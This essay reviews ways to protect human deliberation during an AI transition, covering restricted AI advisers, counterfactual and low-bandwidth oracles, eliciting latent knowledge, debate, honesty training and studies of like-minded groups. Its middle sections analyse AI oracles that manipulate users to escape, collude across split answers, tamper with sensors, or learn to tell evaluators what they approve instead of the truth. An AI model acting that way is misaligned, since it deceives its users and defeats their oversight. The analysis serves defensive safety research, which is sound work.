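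The difficulty comes when the communities want to meet again, because either may have turned hostile while they were apart. Bob's community might have decided that its conclusions were so important that it should spread them by any means that worked. It would then have a strong reason to appear friendly, which would make it hard for Alice's community to judge. Bob's community would find Alice's at least as hard to judge. Christiano thinks it might be very hard to negotiate in good faith with a hostile group until technology had matured, which could be after the most dangerous part of the transition.

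Friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly intentions. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Bob's community has turned hostile. If it sends her a warm greeting, the chance is still 10 per cent, because a hostile community would have sent one too. She needs evidence that a hostile community would find hard to fake. If she had to judge twenty communities, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being hostile, the chance that all of them were friendly would be only 12 per cent.

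Christiano's first remedy is for the communities to share details of their history. Bob's community could show Alice's how it had reached its conclusions, including who had argued for them and what had changed people's minds. Suppose every friendly community could produce a convincing history, but a hostile one would succeed only half the time. A convincing history from Bob's community would then lower Alice's estimate of the chance that it was hostile from 10 to about 5 per cent. But if AI let hostile communities forge a convincing history nine times in ten, her estimate would fall only to about 9 per cent.

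To make forgery harder, the communities could exchange observers or agree, before separating, to keep records that each could audit. But an observer who lived with Bob's people for twenty years might come home converted, and Alice would not know whether they had persuaded him honestly. Reading the records would carry a similar risk, because they would contain every argument that had worked on Bob's people. If Alice's AI read them for her, she would have to rely on its opinion of whether Bob's people had reasoned well.

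The second remedy is for Alice and Bob each to join a new, purpose-built community whose origins everyone could trust. Christiano doesn't work out the details, but one version might be a town that both sides founded before they split up, with records of where every resident came from and who had influenced them. A newcomer would then have less reason to fear that her neighbours were secretly working for someone else.

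This seems more promising than trying to verify an entire society, but the residents would still have to trust Alice and Bob, who would arrive after years among people whose histories were less certain. The founders would also greatly influence the town by choosing its residents and deciding what to teach the first children. Even if the town deliberated well, it would have to explain its conclusions to the communities Alice and Bob had left, which might suspect the town of manipulating them both. Christiano calls these approaches exotic and expects the whole process to be messy.

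Communities might instead renew contact in stages, starting with claims that either side can check for itself, such as a mathematical proof or a better battery design, and leaving moral arguments until last. This might expose a careless manipulator early, but a patient one would be honest about the checkable claims to build trust it could exploit later, when the discussion turned to moral questions about the future.

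## What could deliberators safely ask an AI?

A community that refuses all advice from AI may have to decide about things it can't understand. Suppose the members of Alice's enclave must vote on a treaty about weapons that machines designed last year. None of them knows what the weapons do, and finding out on their own would take years. But if they ask an AI, anyone who has corrupted it can influence their vote.

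One compromise is an advisory channel through which AI may answer deliberators' questions under restrictions. The enclave could limit how much the AI says, change what it gains from its answers, or limit what people ask it.

### Twenty yes-or-no answers

An adviser that may say only yes or no can't flatter Alice, show her a frightening film or overwhelm her with facts, but its answers still affect what she does. If she asks n questions and would act differently after every possible series of answers, the adviser can choose among 2^n courses of action. With 20 questions, that is 1,048,576 courses, and 33 answers are enough to identify any one person on Earth.

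Such a channel gives little protection if the adviser chooses its answers for their effect. As an illustration, suppose Bob has corrupted the adviser, and each course of action would help or hurt him by a random amount drawn from a standard normal distribution. The adviser gives whichever series of answers leads to the best course for Bob.

| Yes-or-no answers | Courses to choose from | Bob's average gain |
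|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4.9 |

Cutting the number of answers from twenty to five leaves only 32 of the million courses, but Bob still gets more than 40 per cent of the benefit.

Alice can protect herself better by carefully choosing which courses of action she asks the adviser to pick from. The adviser can't do her much harm if she would be content with any of them, even if there are a million, but a single answer is enough to lead her into disaster if one of only two options is disastrous. She might therefore ask which of 32 crops to plant, but not whether to hand over the enclave's defences.

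She also has to count everything else the adviser controls. If it can reply in any of sixty minutes, its choice of minute can carry almost six times as much information as the yes or no. The enclave could prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

### Oracles with nothing to gain

A limit on length doesn't change the adviser's goals. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for ways to remove an oracle's reasons to manipulate people. They used "oracle" to mean an AI that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent, wanted to escape, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it.

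Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Each time Alice asks a question, a random device determines whether she will see the answer. Usually she will, and the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before she reads it. Occasionally there is an "erasure", in which the answer goes only to an automatic scorer. Once the outcome is known, the scorer rewards the oracle for accuracy.

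Let F be the number Alice wants to know and o the oracle's answer. Let I equal 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which the oracle does best by reporting the value it expects on average. One such rule is −(F − o)². If the oracle thinks a harvest is equally likely to be 4 or 8 tonnes, it scores −4 by answering 6, but −8 on average by answering 8. Its best answer is therefore the value it expects F to have when nobody reads the forecast. It gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because people see its answers only when its reward is zero.

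Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people saw a forecast, the company made 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the forecast figure. For example, a company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its public forecasts stayed wrong because people reacted to them.

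If the network had instead earned its reward from public forecasts, its best answer for that company would have been 10.5, because publishing that forecast would have made it true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to give that answer, but its users have to accept that it describes a world in which they never read its forecasts.

This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. It also proposes a version that erases answers only in the model the AI uses for planning. People would then lose no answers, but they would need to be sure that the AI planned with that model.

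The original design limits what Alice can ask. The scorer needs a result it can measure, so if she asks whether a medical treatment works, someone must try the treatment whenever there is an erasure. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle can learn from only one question in a hundred. Alice also can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might predict that she would, and its answer would then describe a world in which she had read the second oracle's answer.

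This design is poorly suited to the questions that matter most to her enclave. She could ask what share of members will, in ten years, favour creating new people, if the scorer can wait that long to count the votes. But if Bob is going to spend those years manipulating the members, an accurate forecast will include the votes he wins that way. Members who read the forecast might also adopt the predicted majority view just because they expected to end up holding it. The answer could therefore interfere with their deliberation even though the oracle had no reason to manipulate them.

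In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people always read the answer. The oracle chooses it from a short list that its designers believe is safe. Its reward depends only on the current question, so it has no reason to give a harmless answer now to set up a harmful one later.

This takes away the oracle's means of escape but leaves some of its motive to influence events. If Alice asks which company's shares will rise most, the oracle can help make its answer true by naming a company that people will then rush to buy. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer would have been the same if the oracle had said nothing.

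Dividing a long answer between oracles can undo the protection. Suppose designers are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Alice's question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. She asks one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle can choose from only 32 messages, all of them safe on their own, but some of the 1,024 combinations may be dangerous. If Alice can't check the first half before she asks for the second, both oracles may do better by cooperating on a message that gets them released.

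Low-bandwidth oracles could also answer some questions of judgement. To find out which research project is most promising, people could fund the oracle's choice alongside one picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice seemed to them. This would work well for battery research but would be riskier for research on ethics, because the oracle might do best by recommending a project that changed its judges' idea of success.

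Both designs depend on the oracle pursuing the reward its designers set. If Bob has secretly trained it to pursue something else, a reward of zero won't stop it from manipulating Alice.

### Asking only about tomorrow

Alice could also limit the content of her questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) starts from an example of an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera would show after each plan it might follow, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans involve tampering with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The AI must take the tampering into account to predict the video, so in that sense it knows about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want a way to train the AI to answer honestly when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

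They are mainly interested in what they call narrow questions, which people already understand and whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what was happening. For example, Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". If a tiny machine has replaced part of his brain and produced that answer, an AI asked why he said it would clearly be wrong to say that he had learned it at school. But if Alice asks Bob for a random number and a machine in his brain makes him say 7, they would accept "chance" as an explanation, because Alice never had a more detailed one in mind.

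Whether to fill other star systems with people is far outside these limits. Christiano and colleagues suggest approaching such questions through a chain of delegates, each of whom makes only a local judgement.

Alice's AI predicts the version of her that would exist tomorrow under each action it could take today, such as locking her door or leaving it unlocked. She asks narrow questions about these future selves, and may learn that one has eaten and another has missed a meal. She then picks the one whose decisions she would trust most. She can also pick somebody else, for instance if she is about to die or thinks another person would be wiser.

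The AI then predicts whom this delegate would choose, whom that person would choose, and so on. Later delegates may have had time to understand things that Alice can't, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally. After many steps, the AI takes the action today that it expects the last delegate to like most.

The AI can't predict what someone so distant will think about happiness or justice, but Christiano and colleagues think it only has to see that she would be unhappy to find herself powerless. That gives it reason to keep Alice safe and gather flexible influence in the meantime. An unaligned AI that gathers resources for its own future copies has to reason about a similarly long chain.

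The proposal makes four assumptions:

- AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it carries out complex plans to gain influence.
- People are content for AI to do only the basics until they work out what they want.
- The AI can do some basic reasoning about what people want and what they will say in future.
- The people themselves are basically reasonable.

Christiano and colleagues note that the first two are essentially the strategy-stealing assumption, so this advisory channel shares that assumption's weaknesses. If Alice's AI can't keep up with its rivals, the last delegate may have excellent judgement but no resources left to direct.

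### How small errors add up

Each delegate may make a small mistake in choosing the next, and the chain could eventually go badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider this risk reasonable and essentially unavoidable. People's everyday choices already affect who they will be tomorrow, and anyone who hopes to become wiser relies on such a chain. Alice could still grow slowly and cautiously, as she might have without AI.

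This is a good answer for accidental errors, which mostly cancel out, as randomly chosen messages from Bob would. Over 10,000 daily steps, or about 27 years, random shifts of 0.01 units in Alice's values typically add up to about 1 unit. If something pushes every step in the same direction, they add up to 100 units. Ordinary life also includes some steady pressures, but nobody is choosing each of a person's next days from thousands of possibilities to suit their own aims.

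An AI that compares many futures could do this by accident. If it offers Alice a million possible delegates, the one she likes best may only seem wise. Christiano and colleagues raise a version of this problem, and suggest she could pick at random from a range of delegates when she suspects that her favourite is unusually likely to choose badly.

The AI might also find it easier to make later delegates happy than to earn money for them. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would have people in one possible future judge a different one, based on the AI's predictions about it. The AI then gains nothing by making people easy to please, because they aren't judging their own future. But the judges may not want the same things as the people whose future they are judging.

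Later delegates might discover a mistake and wish the AI had acted differently years before. Learning this in time to change course would be useful to the AI, but the delegates may have a reason to keep quiet. They might never have existed if the AI had acted differently.

### The paperclip advertisement

Narrow questions can reveal that Alice has missed a meal, but not that someone has changed her mind in a way she can't understand. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible and designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, Alice decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. Neither she nor anyone else can find anything wrong with how she reached that conclusion. If her AI simply defers to her future self, it will count the advertisement as a success.

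Before Alice watches the advertisement, however, she has no strong preference among the many she could see. Christiano and colleagues propose using this indifference. The AI predicts what she would conclude in each of the futures that look equally good to her today, then compares her conclusion in the actual future with the average.

Suppose she could see any one of 1,000 advertisements. After 999 of them she would spend nothing on paperclips, and after the marketer's she would spend all her money on them. On average, she would spend 0.1 per cent of her money. The gap between 0.1 and 100 per cent gives the AI a reason to go by the average, even though it can't explain how the marketer's advertisement works. Unlike an AI that screens messages, it doesn't have to recognise a manipulative technique or know the right answer about paperclips.

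This relies on manipulation being rare. Christiano and colleagues argue that it normally is, because it happens only when someone selects their actions very carefully. But if paperclip makers had designed 400 of the 1,000 advertisements, the average would rise to about 40 per cent. During a long transition, some powerful AI might be trying to influence Alice in almost every future.

The method is also harder to use against Bob than against mistakes by Alice's own AI, which already compares the actions it could take. To protect her from Bob, her AI has to consider what he might have done instead, which may be harder to work out than what he will do. Christiano and colleagues say it is very unclear whether people could get reliable answers to such questions. If Bob's AI is more capable than Alice's, hers may know that his is searching for persuasive advertisements without being able to identify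 any of them. Christiano and colleagues hope that general reasoning about the search would be enough, but consider this far from certain.

### When the unusual future is the healthy one

Christiano and colleagues also give a case in which the average is wrong. People need a particular mixture of gases at a particular pressure. Suppose slightly different air did them no obvious harm but drove them mad over many years, too gradually for an observer to notice. If an AI compared 1,000 possible atmospheres and 980 of them had this effect, the average future Alice would be mad, and the sane Alice who breathed ordinary air would look like a victim of manipulation.

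They would therefore let other considerations outweigh the average, such as how closely a situation resembles the conditions to which people are adapted. Alice's AI could then prefer ordinary air without knowing why strange air harmed her. But it should not favour whatever would have happened if it had done nothing, because that future might include Bob's advertisements. When it was unsure, it could shield people from some changes or agree with other AIs to slow the pace of change.

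This exception works better for air than for ideas. Suppose one book in a thousand would have turned an eighteenth-century slave owner against slavery. The averaging rule would treat that book like the paperclip advertisement, just as a message filter might have flagged his change of mind. His familiar surroundings would not have helped, because nearly everyone around him accepted slavery.

Alice could reduce the problem by deciding in advance which influences she wants. If she says she would rather hear from people who disagree with her, the futures in which she meets them will look better than the others instead of equally good. But she can ask only for kinds of influence she already knows to value, and the most important book may be one she would never think to request.

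### Letting advisers argue

Alice may find it hard to compare future selves even when every answer is honest. Christiano and colleagues suggest that two powerful AIs could debate which future self she should trust. Each would support its predictions with answers to narrow questions, so she would still need an AI that answered those questions honestly. The hope is that each debater will mention anything the other leaves out.

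Debate seems to help people judge some factual questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers tested judges on 10 scientific and technological discoveries that required expert knowledge. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debates to 57.6 per cent afterwards, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.028), though they were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time.

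The researchers also claim that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. But the p-value for that comparison was 1.0, so the rise is not evidence of a real improvement. Debate sometimes helped weaker AI models acting as judges and sometimes made them less accurate, so Alice should be careful about leaving the judging to a simpler AI that she considers safe.

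How much debate helps also depends on what the judge is missing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which judges had to answer questions about a passage they couldn't see. Debate could do better than a single adviser in these experiments because the debaters brought out evidence from the passage. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. Two advisers could help Alice's enclave by quoting the parts of a treaty that matter, but this might not help much if members couldn't follow the reasoning.

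Moral disagreements are harder to study because researchers can't count how often the judge is right. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) had this limitation because it studied subjective questions. It gave the AI judges personalities that tended to disagree with a debater's position, including a vindictive one that favoured vigilante justice. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they themselves believed, which is reassuring only if their beliefs are sound. If both of Alice's advisers had picked up the same moral mistake in training, the one defending it would have the advantage.

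### Can training make an adviser honest?

All of these arrangements work better if the adviser says what it believes. An obvious way to train it is to ask questions whose answers people can check, reward correct answers, and hope that it stays honest on the questions they can't check. Christiano and colleagues explain why this might fail. The adviser could learn either to report what it believes or to predict what people would accept as correct, and both earn the same reward as long as people judge every answer correctly.

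*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) turns this worry into theorems. In the paper, an answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the adviser's own best guess. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and an AI learns from the labels. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn either to detect faulty code or to predict the engineer's label. The difference appears only when someone later gives it code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

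One theorem shows that if an adviser is "robustly capable" and can learn to predict the mistakes its evaluator makes during training, it will give the answers the evaluator would approve of instead of the honest ones. Robustly capable means that it chooses the best possible policy however conditions change, a standard no real system meets. If the members of Alice's enclave reliably marked down any answer that embarrassed the founders, for example, the adviser could learn to avoid such answers even when they were honest. Random mistakes do less damage because the adviser can't learn to predict them.

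The theorem behind the paper's title applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, as long as it would make some in other situations. If the training method doesn't favor any of the robustly capable AIs it could produce over the others, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdicts instead of an honest one.

The impossibility result shows only that such training can't guarantee honesty, not that it usually fails or that nobody can build an honest AI. It applies to methods that judge an AI only by its behaviour and don't favour honest AIs over dishonest ones that do equally well. It might not apply to a method that examined the AI's internal workings, or to one that favoured honesty for some other reason.

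The theorems leave out part of the difficulty. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question is about the value of one of them. An AI much more capable than people might have no concept that matched Alice's idea of a person or a fair agreement, and then it isn't clear what an honest answer would be.

Encouragingly, they also show that, under suitable conditions, an AI with enough information and ability is honest exactly when it is truthful, so people can reward honesty by grading answers accurately. But this result, like the one about predictable mistakes, assumes that the AI's answers affect nothing except its reward. Alice wants advice so that she can act on it, and acting on an answer can make it true, as with the share forecast.

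Some recent experiments have tried to make models more honest by changing what happens inside them. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) adjusted the numbers passing through a model's layers as it wrote, without retraining it. They spread the adjustment across the layers in a bell curve rather than applying it all at one layer. They measured the results with MASK, a test that separates honesty from knowledge so that ignorance doesn't count as dishonesty. Six of the seven models they tried became more honest. This is useful evidence that people can influence honesty directly, but a higher score falls far short of showing that Alice could trust a model to advise her on her fortune.

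In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), other researchers trained models on simple examples of mistakes followed by honest admissions, to make them more willing to reveal hidden objectives. The models had got these objectives from their instructions, and the researchers warn that objectives acquired during training might behave differently. The method also works only if a model can put its objective into words. If Bob had trained Alice's adviser to favour him, the adviser might be unable to describe that aim.

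It can be hard to tell what honesty training has taught a model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tried to make two censored models from the Chinese Qwen family more honest by training them on examples of honest answers. For comparison, it also trained them on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and replies not designed to teach honesty. Alpaca also produced high honesty scores, but most of the improvement disappeared when DeepSeek, another Chinese model, rewrote the replies used for training. The paper suggests that the original replies may have taught the models non-Chinese values.

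Alice's enclave could make a similar mistake by testing an adviser on questions its members already agreed on. An adviser that had merely absorbed their outlook would pass, and they would have no reason to doubt it when they asked about something they were all wrong about.

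## Do people reason worse when cut off from rivals and outsiders?

When everyone in a community shares a mistake, the correction usually has to come from outside. An outsider may persuade them that they are wrong, or a rival who doesn't share the mistake may do better, so that they either copy the rival or fall behind. Decoupling would remove the pressure from rivals, and an enclave would also shut out most of the outside arguments. The isolation that protects a community from manipulation could therefore also make it reason worse.

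Christiano raised this worry about his own proposal. He thinks competition is an important check on people's sanity and finds removing it scary, though on balance he would still do it. If decoupling worked perfectly, the resources people ended up with would not depend on how well they had thought, and enormous wealth could go to projects that nobody really likes.

### The errors competition catches

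Christiano describes a person who doesn't care what happens to her resources and never wants to think seriously about it. Normally, people who cared more about the future would outcompete her, but under decoupling she keeps her share. He also describes a community whose habits of reasoning are so bad that its members keep getting facts wrong and reach insane conclusions about how to use their wealth. A third example, Charlie, is neither careful nor effective. If he deliberates for long enough, he will build a misaligned AI or drive himself mad. Normally, he would lose a little at a time through carelessness, leaving him with less and less to waste.

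Competition stops the community's insane conclusions only indirectly. Suppose its members believe that dreams foretell the weather, and also that people should fill the galaxy with statues of the community's founder. Planting by dreams ruins their harvests, so they grow poorer and can afford fewer statues. But if AI does the farming, it will forecast the weather properly whatever its owners believe about dreams, and they will stay as rich as their neighbours. Competition might therefore stop punishing bad reasoning because AI did the practical work, even if nobody tried to decouple the two.

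Competition can also be slow to correct mistakes. In the growth model used earlier, a community whose mistakes lower its annual growth rate by 2 percentage points would take decades to fall far behind a wiser rival. And some conclusions, such as that one should expand as fast as possible, help people win whether or not the conclusions are sensible.

Christiano accepts that competition isn't a reliable safeguard or the best one. Careful people could get much of its benefit by looking for choices that would make them lose in open competition, then thinking hard about whether they still endorse them. A community that spends a third of its income on music might do this and decide that the music is worth it. But he fears that most people aren't this careful and would benefit from something that forced them to be honest with themselves.

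### Habits that drift like fashion

Christiano thought of competition as a way to weed out a few people who go wrong. Wei Dai asked whether almost everyone might go wrong without it. He pointed out that today's standards of evidence and argument came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through competition. Conquerors imposed them on some societies, while others adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up with richer countries. Perhaps few people know how to deliberate well without such pressure.

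He also suggested that people's thinking and speech are largely driven by a need to show intelligence, loyalty, wealth and other qualities that win them status, jobs, allies and mates. If AIs take over the competition for resources, it is hard to know what will happen to this motive, so the past is a poor guide to how well people will deliberate. A scientist may check her results carefully because her rivals would enjoy exposing a mistake. If her income no longer depended on her reputation, she might check less. Or she might check just as much, because she would still want her colleagues' admiration, which an AI could not earn for her.

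Status-seeking can also make standards of reasoning drift. Wei Dai compared beliefs to clothes, which people wear partly to show what sort of person they are, and which change from year to year without getting better. Beliefs about how to reason could change in the same way. On this account, some groups acquired unusually effective habits of reasoning by chance, and competition then spread them. Without competition, nothing would counteract the drift.

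A simple model with invented numbers shows how competition could conceal a steady decline. Two communities begin each generation with equally good habits of reasoning. The quality of each community's habits then changes by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of -0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean is negative because a random change to something that works is more likely to damage it than improve it. If the communities never meet, the quality of their habits falls by an average of 3 over ten generations.

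Now suppose that, at the end of each generation, the community with the worse habits copies the other. The better of two such random changes is on average 0.56 above the mean, which more than makes up for the loss of 0.3. Habits then improve by about 0.26 a generation, or 2.6 after ten. People in this second world might conclude that reason naturally advances, and be surprised when their habits got worse after the communities separated.

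This copying can happen without war or bankruptcy, as long as the communities can see each other's results and recognise which habits are better. Better habits are fairly easy to recognise in growing wheat but much harder to recognise in ethics, where a community might copy its neighbour's moral views just because the neighbour was rich.

Technology can also disrupt habits of reasoning without anyone intending it, as Wei Dai thinks cable news and social media have done. An enclave that kept out new technology might prevent further damage, but its members would bring any bad habits they had already picked up.

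### How much is at stake?

Wei Dai said that people could easily lose more than 50 per cent of the future's potential value by failing to deliberate correctly. Among those who fail, he counted people who never abandon a bad idea, and people who fall for one and then ask their AIs to lock it in.

Christiano guessed that the world would lose about 10 per cent of the future's value to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent to "hard" ones. He thought competitive discipline might halve the easy failures but would do little about most of the hard ones. On these figures, competition would save about 5 per cent of the future's value by reducing errors. That is a large amount, but it might be worth giving up to keep deliberation free of competition's other effects. Wei Dai's figure would justify much more caution about shielding deliberation from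 competition, but only to the extent that competition could prevent the losses he had in mind.

Both men guessed their numbers without using data or a model, and Christiano also warned that the concept they were estimating has unclear boundaries. They agreed more about how neglected the problem is. Christiano rated it about as important as AI alignment and guessed that people invest ten to a hundred times less in it.

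Christiano's easy losses come mainly from lock-in, so he leans towards limits on some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. Wei Dai thought Christiano's low estimates implied that nearly everyone would eventually abandon their bad ideas, and he asked what observation or mechanism made Christiano so sure. The question is fair because preventing lock-in only gives people the chance to recover.

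In reply to the historical argument, Christiano said he saw little evidence of widespread, permanent backsliding. He considered whether communist China recovered only because its failure to solve basic material problems forced it to change. If so, a society with secure property and a comfortable life for everyone might not recover. But he didn't see much evidence for this either. He also noted that insecure property and threats of violence play an essential part in many cases where societies have slid backwards a long way, so competition can damage people's reasoning as well as discipline it.

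Wei Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanent backsliding, since nobody can see the far future, and that he was relying on recent observations in the United States. In local policy debates, people had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex. Several people close to him were certain that someone had stolen an election by hacking voting machines, and he couldn't talk them out of it. These examples show how quickly standards of reasoning can slip, but they come from a society with plenty of economic and political competition, so they are weak evidence on whether removing that competition would make reasoning worse.

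### When like-minded people talk

Researchers can't run an experiment on a society without competition, but they can test the narrower claim that people reason worse when they hear only from those who already agree with them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for this claim at length. According to Sunstein (2009), members of a group that separates itself can discredit what outsiders know and believe, so nothing stops their views from becoming more extreme as they keep talking. He writes that such enclaves are "often a breeding ground for extreme movements".

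*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006) describes a 2005 experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens met in groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from mostly liberal Boulder and others from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the two cities ended up significantly further apart. Views within each group also became more alike. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) adds that both changes appeared even in anonymous statements of opinion, which suggests that people weren't merely saying what their neighbours wanted to hear.

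Psychologists usually explain this in two ways. The first is that people want the group's approval, so they move towards its prevailing view, or a little beyond it to stand out in a direction the others admire. The second is that they hear a biased selection of arguments. This explanation depends on what people choose to share, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side of a question. Each of eight like-minded people knows four arguments for the group's view and one against it, chosen at random, so 80 per cent of the arguments each person knows are favourable. If they share only the favourable arguments, each person will end up knowing nearly all ten but still only one opposing argument, and the favourable share will rise to 91 per cent. If they share everything, each will typically also know between five and six opposing arguments, and the favourable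 share will fall to 63 per cent. Discussion can therefore make the group more or less one-sided, depending on whether anyone asks its members for the arguments they would rather leave out.

### What a moderator changes

The Colorado groups had no moderator, discussion rules or briefing. In 2012, the Finnish political scientists Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä tested like-minded groups that had all three, much as groups in a Deliberative Poll do. They surveyed a random sample of 12,000 adults around the city of Turku about immigration and scored the answers from 0 (most opposed) to 14 (most favourable). They left out people near the middle, then randomly assigned volunteers from each side to like-minded groups, mixed groups or a control group that only filled in surveys.

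207 people took part, in 26 groups of about eight. Each came for one day. They heard a balanced briefing on basic facts that left out disputed subjects such as crime statistics, and then talked for about four hours, including lunch. A trained moderator read out rules about respecting others, giving reasons and staying open to other views.

| Initial view and setting | Change in score by the end of the day |
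|---|---|
| Opponents of immigration, mixed groups | +1.8 |
| Opponents, like-minded groups | +0.67 |
| Opponents, control group | +0.49 |
| Supporters, mixed groups | No significant change |
| Supporters, like-minded groups | Small increase, barely significant |
| Supporters, control group | −0.51 |

Opponents who talked only to other opponents became more favourable to immigration, the opposite of what Sunstein's account would predict. Three weeks later, their average score had risen further, to 6.15, compared with 5.05 before the event, and 11 of the 42 had moved from opposing immigration to favouring it. Like-minded groups learned as much as mixed ones. Across all participants, correct answers to questions about immigration rose from 43 to 63 per cent, mostly because of the briefing.

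The control group makes the result less impressive. Opponents who discussed nothing also became more favourable, perhaps because the survey made them think or because extreme scores tend to be less extreme on a second measurement. By the end of the day, opponents in like-minded groups had moved only about 0.2 points more than they did. Supporters in the control group became less favourable, while those in like-minded groups became slightly more favourable, a gap of over half a point in the direction they already leaned. Supporters in mixed groups also held steady, so like-minded company can't be the whole explanation. Discussing immigration in that setting seems to have pushed people towards tolerance, possibly because they wanted to give respectable answers or because prejudice is hard to defend when the rules require reasons.

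The experiment also couldn't separate the effect of the rules from that of the subject, because every group had rules. In a later Finnish experiment, described in *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018), 187 Finnish speakers met in 2014 to discuss the status of Swedish in Finland. All the groups were like-minded, but half had discussion rules and a moderator and half had neither. The groups with neither tended to become more extreme, while rules and moderation helped prevent this. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports the same pattern for attitudes to a linguistic minority. It may well draw on the same project, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

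Lindell and colleagues explain that when everyone in a group agrees, the moderator has the special job of getting people to examine their own arguments and remember that others outside the room think differently and may also have a point. The experiment doesn't show whether the moderator's work mattered more than the written rules.

### Extreme views and bad reasoning

These experiments mostly measure how far opinions moved, an imperfect guide to how well people reasoned. An eighteenth-century group that began with doubts about slavery and came to demand its abolition would have polarised without necessarily reasoning badly. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) reject the usual assumption that moderation is a good outcome of deliberation and polarisation a suspicious one. In the immigration experiment, they found that people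 who became more extreme did not differ from those who became more moderate in their social background or their cognitive and emotional profiles.

Separation can even help people think. In the 1990s, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge called for protected enclaves as part of a just society. Other scholars have argued that disadvantaged people need somewhere to work out their own position before facing those with more power. Alice's enclave rests on a similar idea, though its members might be very rich.

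In a community cut off from rivals and outsiders, uniformity of opinion may be a bigger danger than extremism. *Deliberative Distortions* (2022) treats the two as separate side effects of group discussion, since members can converge on one attitude without moving further from the centre. If they converge on a moderate error, the community loses the dissenters who might have noticed it, and anyone checking only for extremism would miss the problem.

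### From one afternoon to several generations

The experiments imply that a like-minded group isn't bound to radicalise, and that an enclave should not rely on unstructured conversation. They don't show that good procedures would keep an enclave reasoning well for a century. The Finnish participants went home that evening to their jobs, their newspapers, and relatives who disagreed with them. They had no time to become loyal to their groups, and the organisers of the immigration experiment never told them that everyone in the room was on the same side. Members of an enclave would know they were on the same side, and many would be friends or family. Sunstein expects both loyalty and affection to strengthen polarisation.

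People also choose whether to join a community and whether to stay. Even in the Finnish experiment, invited opponents of immigration who didn't attend were significantly more opposed to it than those who did. Doubters are probably the most likely to leave an enclave. If opinions follow a bell curve and the most doubtful tenth of members leave, the average opinion of those who remain shifts by about a fifth of a standard deviation, even though nobody has changed their mind. Moderated discussion can't prevent this shift, which could happen again in every generation.

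It is also unclear how long the effects of good discussion last. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Discussion moved groups towards a fair division whether or not the members were like-minded, but the effect disappeared when they decided alone again. The Finnish opponents of immigration, however, continued to change for at least three weeks. If fair-mindedness wears off after a discussion, an enclave would have to keep holding well-run discussions indefinitely.

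That would be hard to do in isolation, because the safeguards in Finland came from outside the groups. The researchers trained the moderators, wrote the rules and chose the facts in the briefing. An enclave cut off for generations would have to choose its moderators from people who had grown up inside it, with whatever errors it had made. If the community's standards of reasoning drifted, the moderators' standards would probably drift too. Bringing in outsiders would help, but whoever decides which arguments a group has neglected is also well placed to manipulate it, and Bob would be eager to take that role.

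### Replacing competition

Christiano hopes people can agree on arrangements that keep some of the discipline of competition without the damage it does. One is to let people compete only in ways that do little harm, such as states trying to be better places to live. If people can move, a country that reasons badly about medicine or schools will lose residents to its neighbours without anyone conquering it. Enclaves could similarly compete by publishing forecasts that they could all check later, and a community that kept being wrong would have reason to re-examine its habits of reasoning.

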